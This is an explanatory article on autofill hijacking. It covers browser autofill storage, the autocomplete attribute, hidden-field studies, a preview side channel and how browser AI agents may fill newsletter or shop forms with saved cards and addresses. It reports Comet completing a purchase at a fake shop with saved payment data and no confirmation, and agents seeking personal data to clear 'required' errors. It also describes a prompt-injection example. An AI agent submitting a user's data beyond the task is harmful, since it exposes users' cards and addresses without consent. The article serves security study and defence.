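# Autofill hijacking and AI agents: how web forms can obtain saved card and address data

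## What a browser stores and how an agent works in it

Autofill is a browser or password manager feature that stores a person's details, mostly addresses and payment cards, and enters them into web forms. Autofill hijacking means getting whatever fills a form, such as the browser or an AI agent working in it, to release saved data that the user's task did not need.

A user might tell an agent to sign up for a gardening newsletter. The sign-up page has a box for an email address, which is all a newsletter needs. Below it are boxes for a home address, card number and expiry date, perhaps with a note that these details will speed up later orders. Most people would leave those boxes empty or close the tab. But the agent has been told to complete the sign-up, and its browser may well have the address and card saved. If the agent fills in every box and submits the form, the newsletter's operator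 gets the user's card number without breaking into any system.

*Fill in the Blanks* (Lin, Ilia and Polakis, 2020) describes a similar form on a newsletter page, with a visible box for an email address and fields for a home address and phone number hidden by the page's styling. In the gardening example every box is visible, so the outcome depends on the judgement of the person or agent filling in the form.

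### Forms, the DOM and origins

A web form is a group of fields on a page, such as text boxes, drop-down menus and tick boxes. When the user submits the form, the browser sends the contents of the fields to a server. The page's scripts can usually read a field as soon as it has a value, so a site can obtain the data before the user submits the form.

The browser builds each page from HTML code and keeps the result as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). The DOM holds everything on the page, including elements that a person cannot see. Autofill works from this tree, not from the picture on the screen. According to *Autofill*, a guide for developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, every filling operation begins when the browser extracts a form from the DOM. The browser then works out what each field is for, partly from the autocomplete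 attribute, a label that the site's developer can attach to the field.

An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port that a browser's security rules use to identify a site. https://shop.example and https://pay.example have different origins because their hosts differ, even if one company runs both.

### What autofill holds

Chromium's developers use the word "autofill" only for structured, typed information. "Typed" means that the browser labels a stored string as a postal code or a card number, rather than just remembering that the user once entered it in a particular box. The browser can therefore use a card number saved at one shop to fill the card field at any other.

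Most entries are saved during ordinary shopping. When a user submits a form in Firefox, the browser may offer to save the address or card. According to Mozilla's *Form Autofill*, it generally doesn't offer if the form has too little in it, and an address typically needs a street, a city and a postal code. Chrome also asks before saving a card. Google states in *How Chrome protects your autofill and password data* that Chrome does not store full payment details without permission, though it keeps the last four digits of a card the user declined to save so that it doesn't ask about that card again.

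Chromium keeps addresses and cards in a small SQLite database on the device and loads a copy into memory while the browser runs. Each browser profile has its own store. A private ("incognito") window uses the ordinary profile's store, so filling still works there, but Chromium saves nothing new from it. For people who sign in, Google also stores much of the data. According to Google's *Fill out forms automatically in Chrome*, addresses go to the user's Google Account and other details to Google Wallet, the company's store for cards, tickets and identity documents. If the user switches off one of the Wallet settings, the Wallet information stays on the device instead.

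The range of saved data has grown fast. In *Chrome now helps you fill in passport, driver's license, vehicle information*, Jersch (2025) announced that desktop users with enhanced autofill turned on could store passport and driver's licence numbers, number plates and vehicle identification numbers. A month later, in *4 new ways Chrome autofill will simplify your holidays*, Sarraf (2025) added loyalty cards and flight bookings, including confirmation numbers. By June 2026, flight and vehicle details were also available on phones, and Chrome could use passports, driver's licences and Known Traveler Numbers (a US airport-screening identifier) stored in Google Wallet, as Lim and Jersch (2026) reported in *Chrome is bringing advanced autofill capabilities to your phone with Google Wallet*. Chromium's list of field types also has entries for national identity cards.

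Chrome's autofill defaults have also changed. In an earlier version of its help page, Google said that enhanced autofill was off by default and worked only with a limited set of websites and forms. The current page instead describes a setting called "smarter form understanding", which is on by default. Chrome also saves and fills payments, contact details, identity documents and travel information by default. However, its default settings also require the user to confirm with a fingerprint, face or screen lock before Chrome fills sensitive information, which assumes that a person is at the keyboard.

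### Which sites can receive an address or a card

A browser ties each saved password to a site. *Automated Password Extraction Attack on Modern Password Managers*, a 2013 paper, describes how this works. When a user first enters a password, the browser records the location of the page. When the user later visits a login form, the browser fills in the password only if that page's location matches the recorded one closely enough. Google still describes Chrome's password manager this way and presents the matching as a defence against phishing, since a lookalike of a bank's login page has a different address and gets no password.

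Addresses and cards are not tied to a particular site in this way. Google's *Autofill—Web Payment*, a notice about data processing, states that a card the user saves "will be autofilled at other payment websites". For addresses, Sarraf advertised that a signed-in user's home and work addresses were ready to fill on a first visit to any new website. Separate password managers make the same distinction. heise online's *Password manager*, an article on a security researcher's tests of eleven password managers, classes card details, names, phone numbers and addresses as "non-domain-specific" information.

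According to Mozilla, when the user puts the cursor in a field, Firefox analyses the form and tries to classify its fields. It uses the autocomplete attribute if there is one, a simple machine-learning system that recognises card names and numbers, and a long list of text patterns that it matches against field names and labels. Once it recognises a field, such as a street address, it searches the saved data for something to suggest. This process depends on what the fields look like and doesn't use the site's name.

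Browsers do not always offer to fill in a form. Chrome may withhold data from a site that is not secure enough. For instance, the Chromium Blog (2020) announced that Chrome would disable autofill on "mixed forms", which appear on encrypted pages but submit their data over an unencrypted connection, although the password manager kept working on them. Firefox offers address autofill only to users in the fifteen countries listed in Mozilla's *Automatically fill in your address on web forms*. Sometimes the browser fails to recognise a field. None of these limits depends on whether a newsletter needs a card number, and a fraudulent shop with ordinary encryption passes the security checks.

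Origins play a limited part in filling addresses and cards. Payment pages often embed a frame, a page within the page, from another company. Chromium's *Autofill across iframes* gives the example of a merchant's checkout with boxes for the cardholder's name and the expiry date, while the boxes for the card number and security code sit in frames from a payment provider. An advertiser's frame on the same page also has a field. If the user starts from the name box, Chrome may also fill the provider's frames, because the merchant has marked them as allowed to share autofill, but it does not fill the advertiser's frame. If the user starts inside the provider's frame, Chrome passes only the card type, the cardholder's name and the expiry date up to the merchant's page, not the card number.

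These rules protect against embedded frames from other origins, but not against the page itself. In the newsletter case, all the boxes come from one origin, so the browser can fill every one. In practice, any site with a secure connection and a recognisable form can therefore receive a saved address or card if somebody accepts the suggestion.

### How a browser agent works

A browser agent is software that uses a language model to read web pages and to click, type and submit forms for a user. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, a 2026 study of how websites can recognise such agents, describes several current ones, including Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern, which all navigate pages, click, scroll and fill forms. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, also connects to system tools and messaging platforms, which gives it more places to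 find personal data than a browser alone.

These products are built quite differently but share a basic loop, which *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as observing, planning and acting. The agent first captures the state of the page as raw HTML, a screenshot, the accessibility tree (the simplified outline that browsers build for screen readers), or some mixture of these. It gives this observation and the user's task to the language model, which picks the next action. The agent then carries out that action through browser-automation software and observes the page again.

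On the first pass of the loop on the newsletter page, the agent might observe four empty fields and a button. The model decides to enter the email address, and the agent types it. On the next pass, the model decides to press the button. The page then shows the error message "required" beside the address box, which becomes part of the next observation. The model must then choose between leaving the task unfinished, going back to the user, and finding an address somewhere. Cheong and colleagues argue that current agents tend towards the last option because their developers built them to get past obstacles.

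The language model has no memory between passes, so the agent's software adds each observation to a running record called the context. Anything the agent has read, such as a delivery address on an order page it opened ten steps earlier, can therefore still be in the model's input when the agent reaches a form.

The risk to saved cards also depends on where the agent runs. Cheong and colleagues note that some agents launch a dedicated browser, while others run as extensions in the user's existing session. Chromium keeps a separate store for each browser profile, so an extension in someone's everyday browser runs in the same profile as any cards they have saved. A dedicated browser with a new, empty profile has no saved cards to release.

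None of this requires prompt injection, which is text in a page or document that an agent wrongly takes as an instruction. *Scamlexity*, a 2025 test of AI browsers by the security company Guardio, includes a typical example of prompt injection, in which a fake "prove you are human" page has an invisible text box containing a message that the agent could solve the puzzle itself by clicking a button. The newsletter form has some fields and a submit button but no such text, so a filter that looks for injected commands would find nothing.

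### Three routes into the form

Saved or private data can get into a form in three ways, and the differences matter for nearly every result on the subject.

In user-accepted autofill, the user clicks a field, the browser lists the saved entries that fit, and the user picks one. For an address, that single choice fills all the related fields, according to web.dev, Google's site for web developers. Lin and colleagues also describe a preview, in which the browser shows an entry's values in the form while the mouse pointer rests on that entry, before committing them. The protection relies on a person looking at the page, so it depends on how much attention they pay and what they can see there.

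Agent-triggered autofill uses the same saved data, but no person has to accept the fill. Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card from the browser's autofill database and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the human, which made any autofill user-accepted again. Guardio did not report how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows that an agent can submit saved data this way but gives little indication of how common this is. The test also confirms that a saved card can be sent to a shop nobody had visited before.

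A developer can close this route by denying the agent access to autofill data. When OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, its help page said the agent could not access saved passwords or use autofill data, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. A later list of the agent's limits, in OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, does not include autofill. The product may have changed, or OpenAI may only have shortened the help page. Either way, the rule no longer applies, because OpenAI set August 9, 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to OpenAI's desktop app and Chrome extension.

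The remaining route, agent-typed data, doesn't use autofill. The agent types in details from the chat, a file, its stored memory of the user, or an account the user has left open. Cheong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to return a product and supplies only the item's name, the purchase date and the reason. The agent can still reach the full order history and payment details because the user is logged in to the shop. Neither a ban on autofill like the one Atlas had nor Chrome's fingerprint check would stop the agent from entering this data.

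Once the browser has written a card number into a field, an agent that reads the page's HTML may receive the number in its next observation and be able to type it elsewhere later.

Experiments, however, often test just one route, so a figure for how often agents leak data means little without the route the data took. Lin and colleagues studied browsers filling in forms for people. Guardio used a fake shop to test Comet, an agent with access to the browser's saved data. In *GapLeak* the personal data was in files, calendars and account pages, so its disclosure rates don't show whether the same agents would have let Chrome fill in a saved card. Comet's behaviour at a checkout likewise doesn't show how readily it would search a user's files to complete a form.

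## How a page asks for an address or a card: the autocomplete attribute

Each box on the gardening newsletter's form can carry an autocomplete attribute, a label such as postal-code or cc-number that the user never sees.

### From a switch to a vocabulary

The attribute began as a switch. With "on", a browser could remember what the user typed and offer it again later. With "off", it was supposed to do neither. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, the part of the HTML Standard that covers forms, keeps both values, and its example of data that calls for "off" is the activation code for a nuclear weapon. (WHATWG is the standards group that maintains HTML.)

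An on/off switch doesn't indicate what a field is for, so early autofill had to guess from the field's name in the code, the text beside it and any placeholder inside it. WHATWG's *Autocomplete Types*, the proposal for more detailed labels, explains why this often failed. A field called "name" might be for a surname, a full name or a username, and nobody could maintain reliable patterns for every language. Some developers couldn't choose sensible field names because their server software set them. Anyone who wanted autofill to work well had to reverse-engineer how each browser guessed.

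An older standard, RFC 3106, tried to solve this by prescribing field names. But a field's name is also the key under which the server receives its value, so a site that renamed its fields had to change its server code too. WHATWG's *Proposal for autocompletetype Attribute in HTML5 Specification* listed Google Toolbar as the only software known to support RFC 3106. The proposal, which Chromium autofill developer Ilya Sherman sent to the standards mailing list, avoided the renaming problem by putting the label in a separate attribute. Chrome 15 included an experimental version. The detailed vocabulary entered the standard on 1 August 2012 with a change entitled *The second coming of autocomplete* (2012).

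The proposal warned that accurate labels could help malicious sites identify and extract private data. It left the remedy to the makers of autofill products, on the grounds that a product that is good at guessing what a field is for is just as exposed. A commenter in *Security of autofill*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) discussion, later argued similarly that autofill was far older than the labels and that the labels didn't make its dangers worse. That is mostly right for a box marked "Card number" in English, which browsers would recognise anyway, but it is less convincing for a field with a meaningless name, which a browser might not recognise without the autocomplete label.

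### requestAutocomplete

Chrome also tried a function, requestAutocomplete(), that let a page's script request saved data from the browser without a visible form. MacCaw, who had proposed a similar function, welcomed it in *Chrome's requestAutocomplete()* as a step towards removing forms altogether.

Koch (2016), in *Intent to deprecate and remove*, put the function's usage at "effectively 0%" and noted that no other browser engine supported it. The Chrome team had moved on to PaymentRequest, a new payment standard with support from several browsers. The usage figure was so low that Rick Byers, one of the engineers who approved the removal, checked whether the usage counter worked. It did, and within four days the group had agreed to remove the function without the usual warning period.

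A developer at Mozilla doubted that PaymentRequest could replace the older function, since many shops combine checkout and account creation in one form and the new standard handled only payment. Mozilla nevertheless dropped the function and kept the code that reads autocomplete labels. In the W3C TAG design review *Eligibility for autofill* (2023), Stephen McGruer, who worked on Chrome and on web payments, acknowledged that PaymentRequest and related efforts had "not strongly succeeded". Many shops still collect card numbers through ordinary form fields and use the labels to ask for them.

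### The grammar and the names

A label is one or more words in a fixed order, separated by spaces. In the standard's example, a form for sending two gifts uses "section-blue shipping street-address" for one recipient and "section-red shipping street-address" for the other. The first word groups related fields, and its wording has no meaning for the browser. For example, WHATWG forbids browsers from treating "section-child" as a request for the user's daughter's address. The second word can be "shipping" or "billing".

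A contact type may follow, but only for phone numbers, email addresses and messaging accounts. W3C's *Autocomplete attribute has valid value* lists five: home, work, mobile, fax and pager. The field name comes next and is the only required part of a detailed label. A developer can also add "webauthn" at the end, which makes the browser offer passkeys and similar credentials.

The browser reads the words in the autocomplete attribute from last to first. If it doesn't recognise the field name, or finds too many words, it ignores the attribute and guesses what the field is for.

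| Field name | What it asks for | Example in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| street-address | Street address, over several lines | 32 Vassar Street, MIT Room 32-G524 |
| address-line1 to address-line3 | The same address, one line per field | 32 Vassar Street |
| address-level1 | State, province or other broadest division | MA |
| address-level2 | Usually the city or town | Cambridge |
| address-level3, address-level4 | Smaller divisions, in countries that use them | none |
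| postal-code | Postal code | 02139 |
| country, country-name | Country, as a code or a name | US |
| cc-name | Full name on the card | Tim Berners-Lee |
| cc-given-name, cc-additional-name, cc-family-name | Parts of that name | Tim; none; Berners-Lee |
| cc-number | Card number | 4114360123456785 |
| cc-exp | Expiry date | 2014-12 |
| cc-exp-month, cc-exp-year | Parts of that date | 12; 2014 |
| cc-csc | Security code | 419 |
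| cc-type | Type of card | Visa |

The vocabulary also includes values for names, email addresses, phone numbers, birthdays, gender, job titles and photographs. It has no values for passports, driver's licences or number plates, so Chrome has to recognise fields for those newer kinds of saved data in some other way.

### What the standard leaves to the browser

On an input of type "hidden", the autocomplete attribute describes a value the page has already supplied, rather than requesting one from the browser. In WHATWG's example, a payment form has two such inputs, which give the currency as Swiss francs and the amount as 15.00 so that the browser can suggest a suitable card. A page designed to collect data covertly would instead use an ordinary text field and hide it with styling. The standard has no rule against filling such a field, and it even encourages developers to hide, show and rearrange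 address fields to match each country's conventions.

The standard has few rules about privacy in general. It requires a browser to fill a field only with a value the user could have entered, and to fill the fields in one group with data about the same person, address and card. If a field's label is "off", the browser should neither remember nor offer data for it, but may let the user override this. At a 2025 meeting recorded in W3C's *Autofill for dynamically changing forms* (2025), Ricky Mondello of Apple doubted that any browser still obeyed "off" for passwords. The participants agreed that some browsers obey it for other data in certain cases.

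The larger gaps concern consent. In the 2023 design review, Schwering, a Google engineer, told the W3C TAG that the standard did not specify what information a browser may share, what the user must do first, or which origins may receive the data. Schwering wanted it to include rules about origins. One reviewer quoted the view of Anne van Kesteren, an editor of the HTML Standard, that autofill is part of the browser's interface and each browser should decide how it works. Showing a list of suggestions and waiting for a click is therefore a convention among browser makers, and a browser could follow the standard without doing so.

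An autocomplete label is only a request by the page's developer for a type of data. Its syntax has no way to state why the data is needed, and nobody checks that a site with a cc-number field has anything to sell. The "required" attribute, which blocks submission while a field is empty, is also the developer's choice. The closest thing to a stated purpose is the transaction amount, which the page also supplies.

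According to the proposal, sites would use the labels because autofill helps them complete sales. At the 2025 meeting, Yoav Weiss of Shopify reported that customers used autofill in a third of guest checkouts, with a 41% increase in completion rate. But a site that wants data it doesn't need has as much reason to label its fields correctly. A browser or an agent can treat cc-number on the newsletter form as good evidence that the operator wants a card number, but not as evidence that a newsletter requires one.

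### From label to filled field

Chrome's procedure is the best documented. The process that displays the page extracts the form from the DOM, then sends the form's attributes, its fields and their current values to the main browser process, which classifies each field.

According to Chromium's developer guide, Chrome gives priority to the autocomplete label when it decides a field's type. Crowdsourced classifications, which Chrome downloads from a server, come next. Chrome browsers contribute to these by sending "votes" on field types, for example when somebody submits a form. Local guesses, which match text patterns against the form, come last. Unlike labels, they apply only if the form has at least three fields and the patterns find at least three different types, with exceptions for a few types such as email addresses and card security codes. The label "off" is an exception to the order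 of priority because it doesn't override the other methods. Finally, Chrome corrects combinations that make no sense, such as a street-address field followed by address-line1.

A page can receive saved data without using the autocomplete attribute, because browsers can guess what a field is for. *Oversharing with the browser's autofill* (2016) described browsers falling back on the name and id that a developer gives a field in the code.

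The browser then sorts the fields into sections and fills the fields in each section together. A page can set a field's section with a word starting with "section-" in the autocomplete attribute. Otherwise, Chrome chooses the sections itself and normally puts address fields and card fields in different ones.

The label can narrow which saved entries the browser suggests. If someone has typed one address into shipping fields and another into billing fields, a later shipping field should bring up only the shipping address.

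Once the user accepts an entry, the browser writes its values into the section, adapting them where necessary. In one of WHATWG's examples, the middle name "Ines" becomes "I" in a box that holds a single character. Under the standard, the browser acts as if the user had changed the field, so the page's scripts can read the value as they would read typed text. Smashing Magazine's *The Autofill Dark Pattern* (2021) lists this access as one of autofill's two main privacy risks, along with browsers filling fields the user can't see.

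### One form, two suggestions

The newsletter form might look like this in HTML:

```html
<form method="post" action="/subscribe">
  <label>Email
    <input type="email" name="f1" autocomplete="email"></label>
  <label>Street address
    <textarea name="f2" autocomplete="street-address"></textarea></label>
  <label>Postal code
    <input name="f3" autocomplete="postal-code"></label>
  <label>Card number
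    <input name="f4" autocomplete="cc-number"></label>
  <label>Expiry date
    <input name="f5" autocomplete="cc-exp"></label>
  <button>Subscribe</button>
</form>
```

The field names f1 to f5 are meaningless, but a browser can recognise all five fields from their labels. Suppose the user has saved one address and one card, clicks the email box and accepts the entry that appears.

Many web pages state or imply that a site gets all of a user's saved data once the user autofills a form. *Security of Autocomplete* (Alastair, 2018), a message on a W3C mailing list, describes a typical case in which the user chooses to fill a form from its name field and address and card fields hidden off-screen are filled too. If the browser fills the hidden fields, autofill is working as intended for the address, but Chromium's source code contradicts the claim about the card.

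Chrome stores addresses and cards as two different kinds of record. An address record also holds the person's name, phone number and email address, so Chrome fills the email box from the same record as the street address and postal code. A card record holds the card number and expiry date.

| Field | User accepts an address entry at the email box | User accepts a card entry at the card number box |
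|---|---|---|
| email | filled | not filled |
| street-address | filled | not filled |
| postal-code | filled | not filled |
| cc-number | not filled | filled |
| cc-exp | not filled | filled |

A page might try to defeat the separation by giving all five fields the same "section-" word. Chrome respects that grouping, so a card field can end up in an address section. Chromium's *[Autofill] Fix crash via unrelated field in address form*, a code change from around Chrome 123, shows that when Chrome fills a section from an address record, it checks each field's type, marks a card field as "unrelated" and skips it. The change included a test in which a name and a card number share one section, but the test confirms only that the browser doesn't crash, so the evidence for the skipping is the code itself. A later listing of Chromium's filling code still has separate folders for addresses and payments,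 along with the file that defines the reasons for skipping a field.

Firefox also separates addresses from cards. Mozilla's source code defines two section types, "address" and "creditCard", and its guessing code sorts field names into the same two categories.

In Chrome and Firefox, accepting an email suggestion can give the site a home address but not a card. The user must accept a second suggestion to fill the card, and Chrome may ask them to authenticate before it fills the number. Browser makers chose this separation. The standard requires fields in one group to use data about the same person, address and card, which would allow a browser to fill all five boxes at once.

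It also gives little protection when an agent fills the form. An agent that clicks suggestions can accept the address and then the card. An agent that types the values ignores sections. Chrome's filling service for agents is a separate mechanism.

### The autofill event

The fields an address form needs depend on the country: a US address needs a state, while other countries' addresses have different parts. A shop may not know the country until autofill runs. Weiss explained at the W3C meeting that honest shops therefore include hidden fields for every part they might need, let autofill fill them, and then rearrange the form. WICG's *Autofill Event*, a draft specification that Weiss edits, notes that bad actors abuse the same technique.

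Under the draft, the browser signals the page just before writing saved data. In *Intent to Experiment*, Weiss (2026) planned an origin trial for Chrome 147 to 152, which would let websites sign up to test the feature on real users. Firefox's and Safari's developers had not given a position. According to Microsoft's *Autofill Event*, Edge offers the same trial until 5 January 2027.

According to Chrome for Developers' *The autofill event is in origin trial* (2026), the event gives the page a list of the fields the browser is about to fill, each with its value, and a function called refill. If the saved country is Germany, for example, a script can add a menu of German states and call refill, and the browser fills the changed form again. The draft allows one refill per fill, within a time limit the browser sets.

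On the newsletter form, accepting the address entry would give the page the email address, street address and postal code. A script could have read these values a moment later anyway, but the autofill event also confirms that the browser supplied them. Chrome for Developers presents this as useful for analytics because a site can now measure how often its visitors use autofill. In a review of the draft, Heather Flanagan objected that sites may not need to know whether a person typed their data or autofilled it. An agent that types an address triggers no autofill event.

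The refill is a harder case because the page can change the form after the user has agreed to fill it. In the discussion under *Intent to Prototype* (Weiss, 2026), Chris Thompson, writing for Chrome's web security team, saw no serious concern but asked for a clearer statement that a page could receive only data the user had already agreed to share. Weiss replied that neither the draft nor the existing standard specified this.

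Weiss pointed instead to a proposed new label, "full-address", which would tell the browser to ask permission for the whole address at the start. Some browser makers had told Weiss they would need it. Others felt that a user who agrees to share specific parts of an address has also agreed to share the more general parts. Thompson expected it would be hard to make users understand how much they were sharing.

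Much of this exposure existed before the event. At the 2025 meeting, McGruer said that Chrome already refills some forms automatically, and Mondello said that Safari waits briefly after a fill, then checks the form again and fills what has changed. Mondello also recalled that Safari's address prompt lists all the address data, including parts the current form has no fields for, so the prompt would cover fields that a page adds later. If a page added a card field during an address refill, Chrome's check for unrelated fields should leave it empty, though the draft doesn't require this.

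## Hidden fields and browser defences, 2016 to 2024

A person can see the street address box on the newsletter form and leave it empty. A page can prevent this by hiding the box with styling while keeping it in the DOM, where autofill still finds it.

### The demonstrations of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 the web developer Stoyan Stefanov tested whether browsers would autofill fields that users couldn't see, and described the result in *Oversharing with the browser's autofill*. Chrome left an input of type "hidden" empty but filled ordinary text fields positioned off the edge of the screen. His test page showed only a field for a first name, with fields for an email address and a phone number placed off-screen, and Chrome and Safari filled all three. Off-screen positioning also has a legitimate use, which is to give screen readers text that sighted users don't need.

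Before filling in a form, Chrome did not show that it would include the phone number. It did display the email address, but a user could easily assume this was only there to tell one saved profile from another. Safari listed everything it was about to fill in, but the user had to notice that the list had more items than the form had visible fields.

The problem reached the press in January 2017, when the Finnish developer Viljami Kuosmanen published a similar demonstration. The form showed boxes for a name and an email address. According to MalwareTips' *Browser autofill profiles can be abused for phishing attacks*, autofill also filled six boxes that the user couldn't see: phone number, organisation, address, postal code, city and country. Silicon Republic's *Users beware* (2017) listed Chrome, Safari and Opera among the vulnerable browsers.

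Kuosmanen told reporters that the idea resembled a honeypot, a hidden field that websites use to catch spam bots (BetaNews, 2017). Honeypots work because bots fill in every field they find, including those a person can't see to type into. Autofill can also fill in these hidden fields when a person uses the form.

Firefox was unaffected because it had no multi-box autofill. Users had to pick a value for each box separately, according to Daniel Veditz, Mozilla's principal security engineer, whom Make Tech Easier cited. Filling boxes one at a time is a strong defence because nobody knowingly clicks a box they can't see, but it removes most of the convenience of autofill. Mozilla later added ordinary form autofill, and Firefox became the browser that filled hidden fields most readily.

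### How common hidden fields were

In the first broad study of the problem, Lin and colleagues tested seven ways of concealing a field in Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge, Opera and Brave. Two use the styling properties meant for hiding things, display and visibility. The other five make the field transparent, cover it with something else, shrink it to nothing, move it off the screen, or place it outside the visible part of its containing element.

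All six browsers filled text boxes hidden in any of those five ways. Only Firefox also filled text boxes hidden with the display or visibility properties, but Chromium-based browsers still selected the matching entry in drop-down menus hidden with those properties.

To find out how often real websites contained such fields, the researchers crawled the 100,000 most popular sites in the Alexa ranking in November and December 2019, using modified versions of Chromium and Firefox. The crawler followed links from each landing page to other pages on the same site. It clicked every text box, recorded which fields the browser would fill, and checked whether a person could see them.

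| | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a form the browser would fill | 21,589 | 31,621 |
| Of these, sites with a hidden field it would fill | 5,295 (24.5%) | 1,843 (5.8%) |
| Pages with a form the browser would fill | 92,063 | 83,054 |
| Of these, pages with a hidden field it would fill | 8,760 (9.5%) | 2,776 (3.3%) |

The paper's abstract gives the 5.8% as a share of forms, but the results show it is a share of sites. The crawler couldn't reach pages behind a login and went only one link deep, so the authors regard their counts as a lower bound.

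The hidden fields were often for fairly harmless data, such as a country or state, but many were for names, email addresses, phone numbers or street addresses. Hidden fields for card data were rare. Fifteen sites had one for a card's expiry date that Chrome would fill, and the study reported no site that collected a card number this way.

A hidden field doesn't prove bad intent, and the researchers did not claim to know why each site had one. On 272 of the 1,843 Chrome sites, every hidden field had a visible counterpart, which is consistent with a honeypot. The email marketing company Mailchimp used honeypots in its sign-up forms, but Chrome's autofill filled them in, so the forms rejected real subscribers as bots.

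Other cases are harder to excuse. A Brazilian shop's form for calculating delivery times from a postal code had hidden fields for the customer's full name, email address and phone number. On 27 sites, newsletter code from a marketing company showed a box for an email address and hid two more for the subscriber's first and last names. A comment in the code urged developers not to delete the hidden fields, and the form sent its contents straight to the marketing company. The hidden fields had the autocomplete value "off", which Chromium-based browsers ignored.

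### What the preview leaked

Lin and colleagues also found a way to learn saved data from people who never accepted a suggestion. It used the preview that browsers show while the mouse pointer rests on a saved entry. The browser draws the previewed values in a layer that the page's scripts can't read, but scripts could detect slight changes in a field's appearance during the preview, such as in its background colour.

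A drop-down menu changed only if one of its options matched the saved value. A page could therefore hide a set of menus filled with guesses, wait for the pointer to cross the suggestion, and work out the correct guess from the menus that changed, even though the browser never gave it the value directly.

The researchers' implementation tested about 100,000 guesses in four to five seconds on a desktop computer. By their count, New York has roughly 102,000 named streets, bridges, rail lines and similar places, so one pass could cover a whole city's street names. There are far more possible card numbers, so an attacker would have needed a shortlist, such as a batch of stolen numbers without the cardholders' names. Chromium did not match card numbers against menus, but the researchers bypassed this by replacing text boxes with menus after the user's click.

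The attack worked in every Chromium-based browser tested, including in private windows. The user only had to click a field and move the pointer over the suggestion, which revealed the data even if they then decided against autofill.

Google treated this as a security flaw. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2020), the release notes for Chrome 84, lists the flaw at medium severity with a $500 reward for Lin and colleagues. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2020-6521*, gives 84.0.4147.89 as the first Chrome version without the leak. In their slides, Lin and colleagues list a second vulnerability number from 2021 and add that Chrome had fixed the technique of replacing text boxes with menus.

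The slides also note that hidden fields could still collect data. One likely reason for the different treatment is that the preview leak bypassed a user's refusal, which is a bug. Hidden fields receive data after the user has agreed to fill the form, so a browser maker can regard this as intended behaviour.

### Thirty password managers in 2024

Four years later, Fu and Wang's *Leaky Autofill* extended the test to 24 browser extensions for password managers, each with at least 100,000 users, including 1Password, LastPass and Bitwarden. It also covered the six browsers from the earlier study and raised the number of concealment methods to fifteen. The new methods include clipping a field's visible area to nothing and setting its text size to zero.

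The researchers built three forms and hid the most sensitive fields in each: the phone number and address in the contact form, the card number in the card form, and the password in the login form. Not every manager fills every kind of form, so 30 managers and three forms gave 69 working combinations. Testing each combination with fifteen methods of hiding fields, minus three cases that Safari didn't support, gave 1,032 scenarios. The managers filled the hidden field in 606 of them, or 58.7%.

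| Form | Built into the browser | Separate managers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | 75.3% | 50.9% | 59.4% |
| Card details | 75.3% | 38.8% | 48.6% |
| Login | 92.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |
| All three | 80.9% | 51.0% | 58.7% |

The paper describes built-in managers as 4.07 times more likely than separate ones to fill hidden fields, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Built-in managers filled the field in 216 scenarios and left it empty in 51, or odds of about 4.2 to 1. Separate managers filled it in 390 and left it empty in 375, or about even odds. In percentage terms, built-in managers filled hidden fields about 1.6 times as often.

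The gap is also a weaker measure of skill at detecting hidden fields than it appears. Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave share Chromium's code and gave identical results throughout, so the six browsers amount to about three independent designs. Some of the separate managers' good results did not come from detecting hidden fields. Kaspersky and NordPass, for example, offered to fill certain forms only from the sensitive field itself, which a user can't click if it is out of sight. Those forms account for 60 of the 375 scenarios in which a separate manager left the field empty. In other cases the manager failed to recognise the form once a field had disappeared.

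The 58.7% figure is an average over laboratory combinations, each weighted equally whether the concealment method is common or obscure, so it does not measure the risk on an ordinary website.

The managers filled hidden fields in only 22% of scenarios that used the three standard methods of hiding an element, compared with 68% for the other twelve methods. Browsers had barely improved since 2020, except that Safari now skipped fields shrunk to zero or near-zero size.

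Separating addresses from cards does not stop a form from showing a harmless-looking card field, such as the name on the card, and hiding the card number field. A user who accepts a card suggestion in the visible field can fill both. Chrome filled the hidden card number under eleven of the fifteen methods, and Firefox filled it under all fifteen.

### Hidden password fields and the user's click

The password managers did worst on login forms, where the threat is third-party code on the page, such as a malicious browser extension or an advertiser's script, rather than the site itself. A dishonest newsletter site that hides a password field gets, at most, the password saved for that site.

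Princeton CITP's *No boundaries for user identities* documented two tracking scripts in use on real websites. The scripts inserted an invisible login form into pages, and the browser's login manager filled it in automatically. They then read the email address and sent a hash of it (a scrambled form that still identifies the same person) to outside servers. The researchers found no password theft on the 50,000 sites they analysed.

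A later test appears to contradict Fu and Wang's login results. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) describes a toolkit that runs more than 120 security checks inside a browser. One check creates a login form, hides it or moves it off-screen, and tests whether the browser fills in any credentials. The password fields stayed empty unless a user visibly interacted with them. A year earlier, Fu and Wang had found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Opera and Brave filled hidden password fields under all fifteen methods.

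The user's click most likely explains why Fu and Wang's findings differ from Cohen's. Fu and Wang set out to trigger autofill as a user would and then read the fields, while Cohen's check involved no user action. Cohen also found that browsers wouldn't let a script read an autofilled password until the user had acted, and a script can't distinguish a withheld password from an empty field.

Neither study ran the test both ways, though, so this remains an inference. Cohen used newer browsers and doesn't make clear whether each one had a login saved for the test page. If one didn't, its field would have been empty anyway. The check also covered only passwords, so it is not evidence that browsers have stopped filling hidden address or card fields.

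If the explanation is right, requiring a click stops a page from collecting data from visitors who only open it, but does little to protect people who want to use autofill. In Stefanov's and Kuosmanen's demonstrations, the user clicked to fill the boxes they could see, and the same click also filled the hidden ones.

### Why browsers fill fields that nobody can see

The obvious remedy is for browsers to skip every field that the user can't see, and some already try. Fu and Wang found that Chromium's visibility check relies mainly on a field's size and catches fields hidden with the standard properties, but few hidden by other methods. Firefox's code had a function to check whether a field was visible, but the autofill process never called it.

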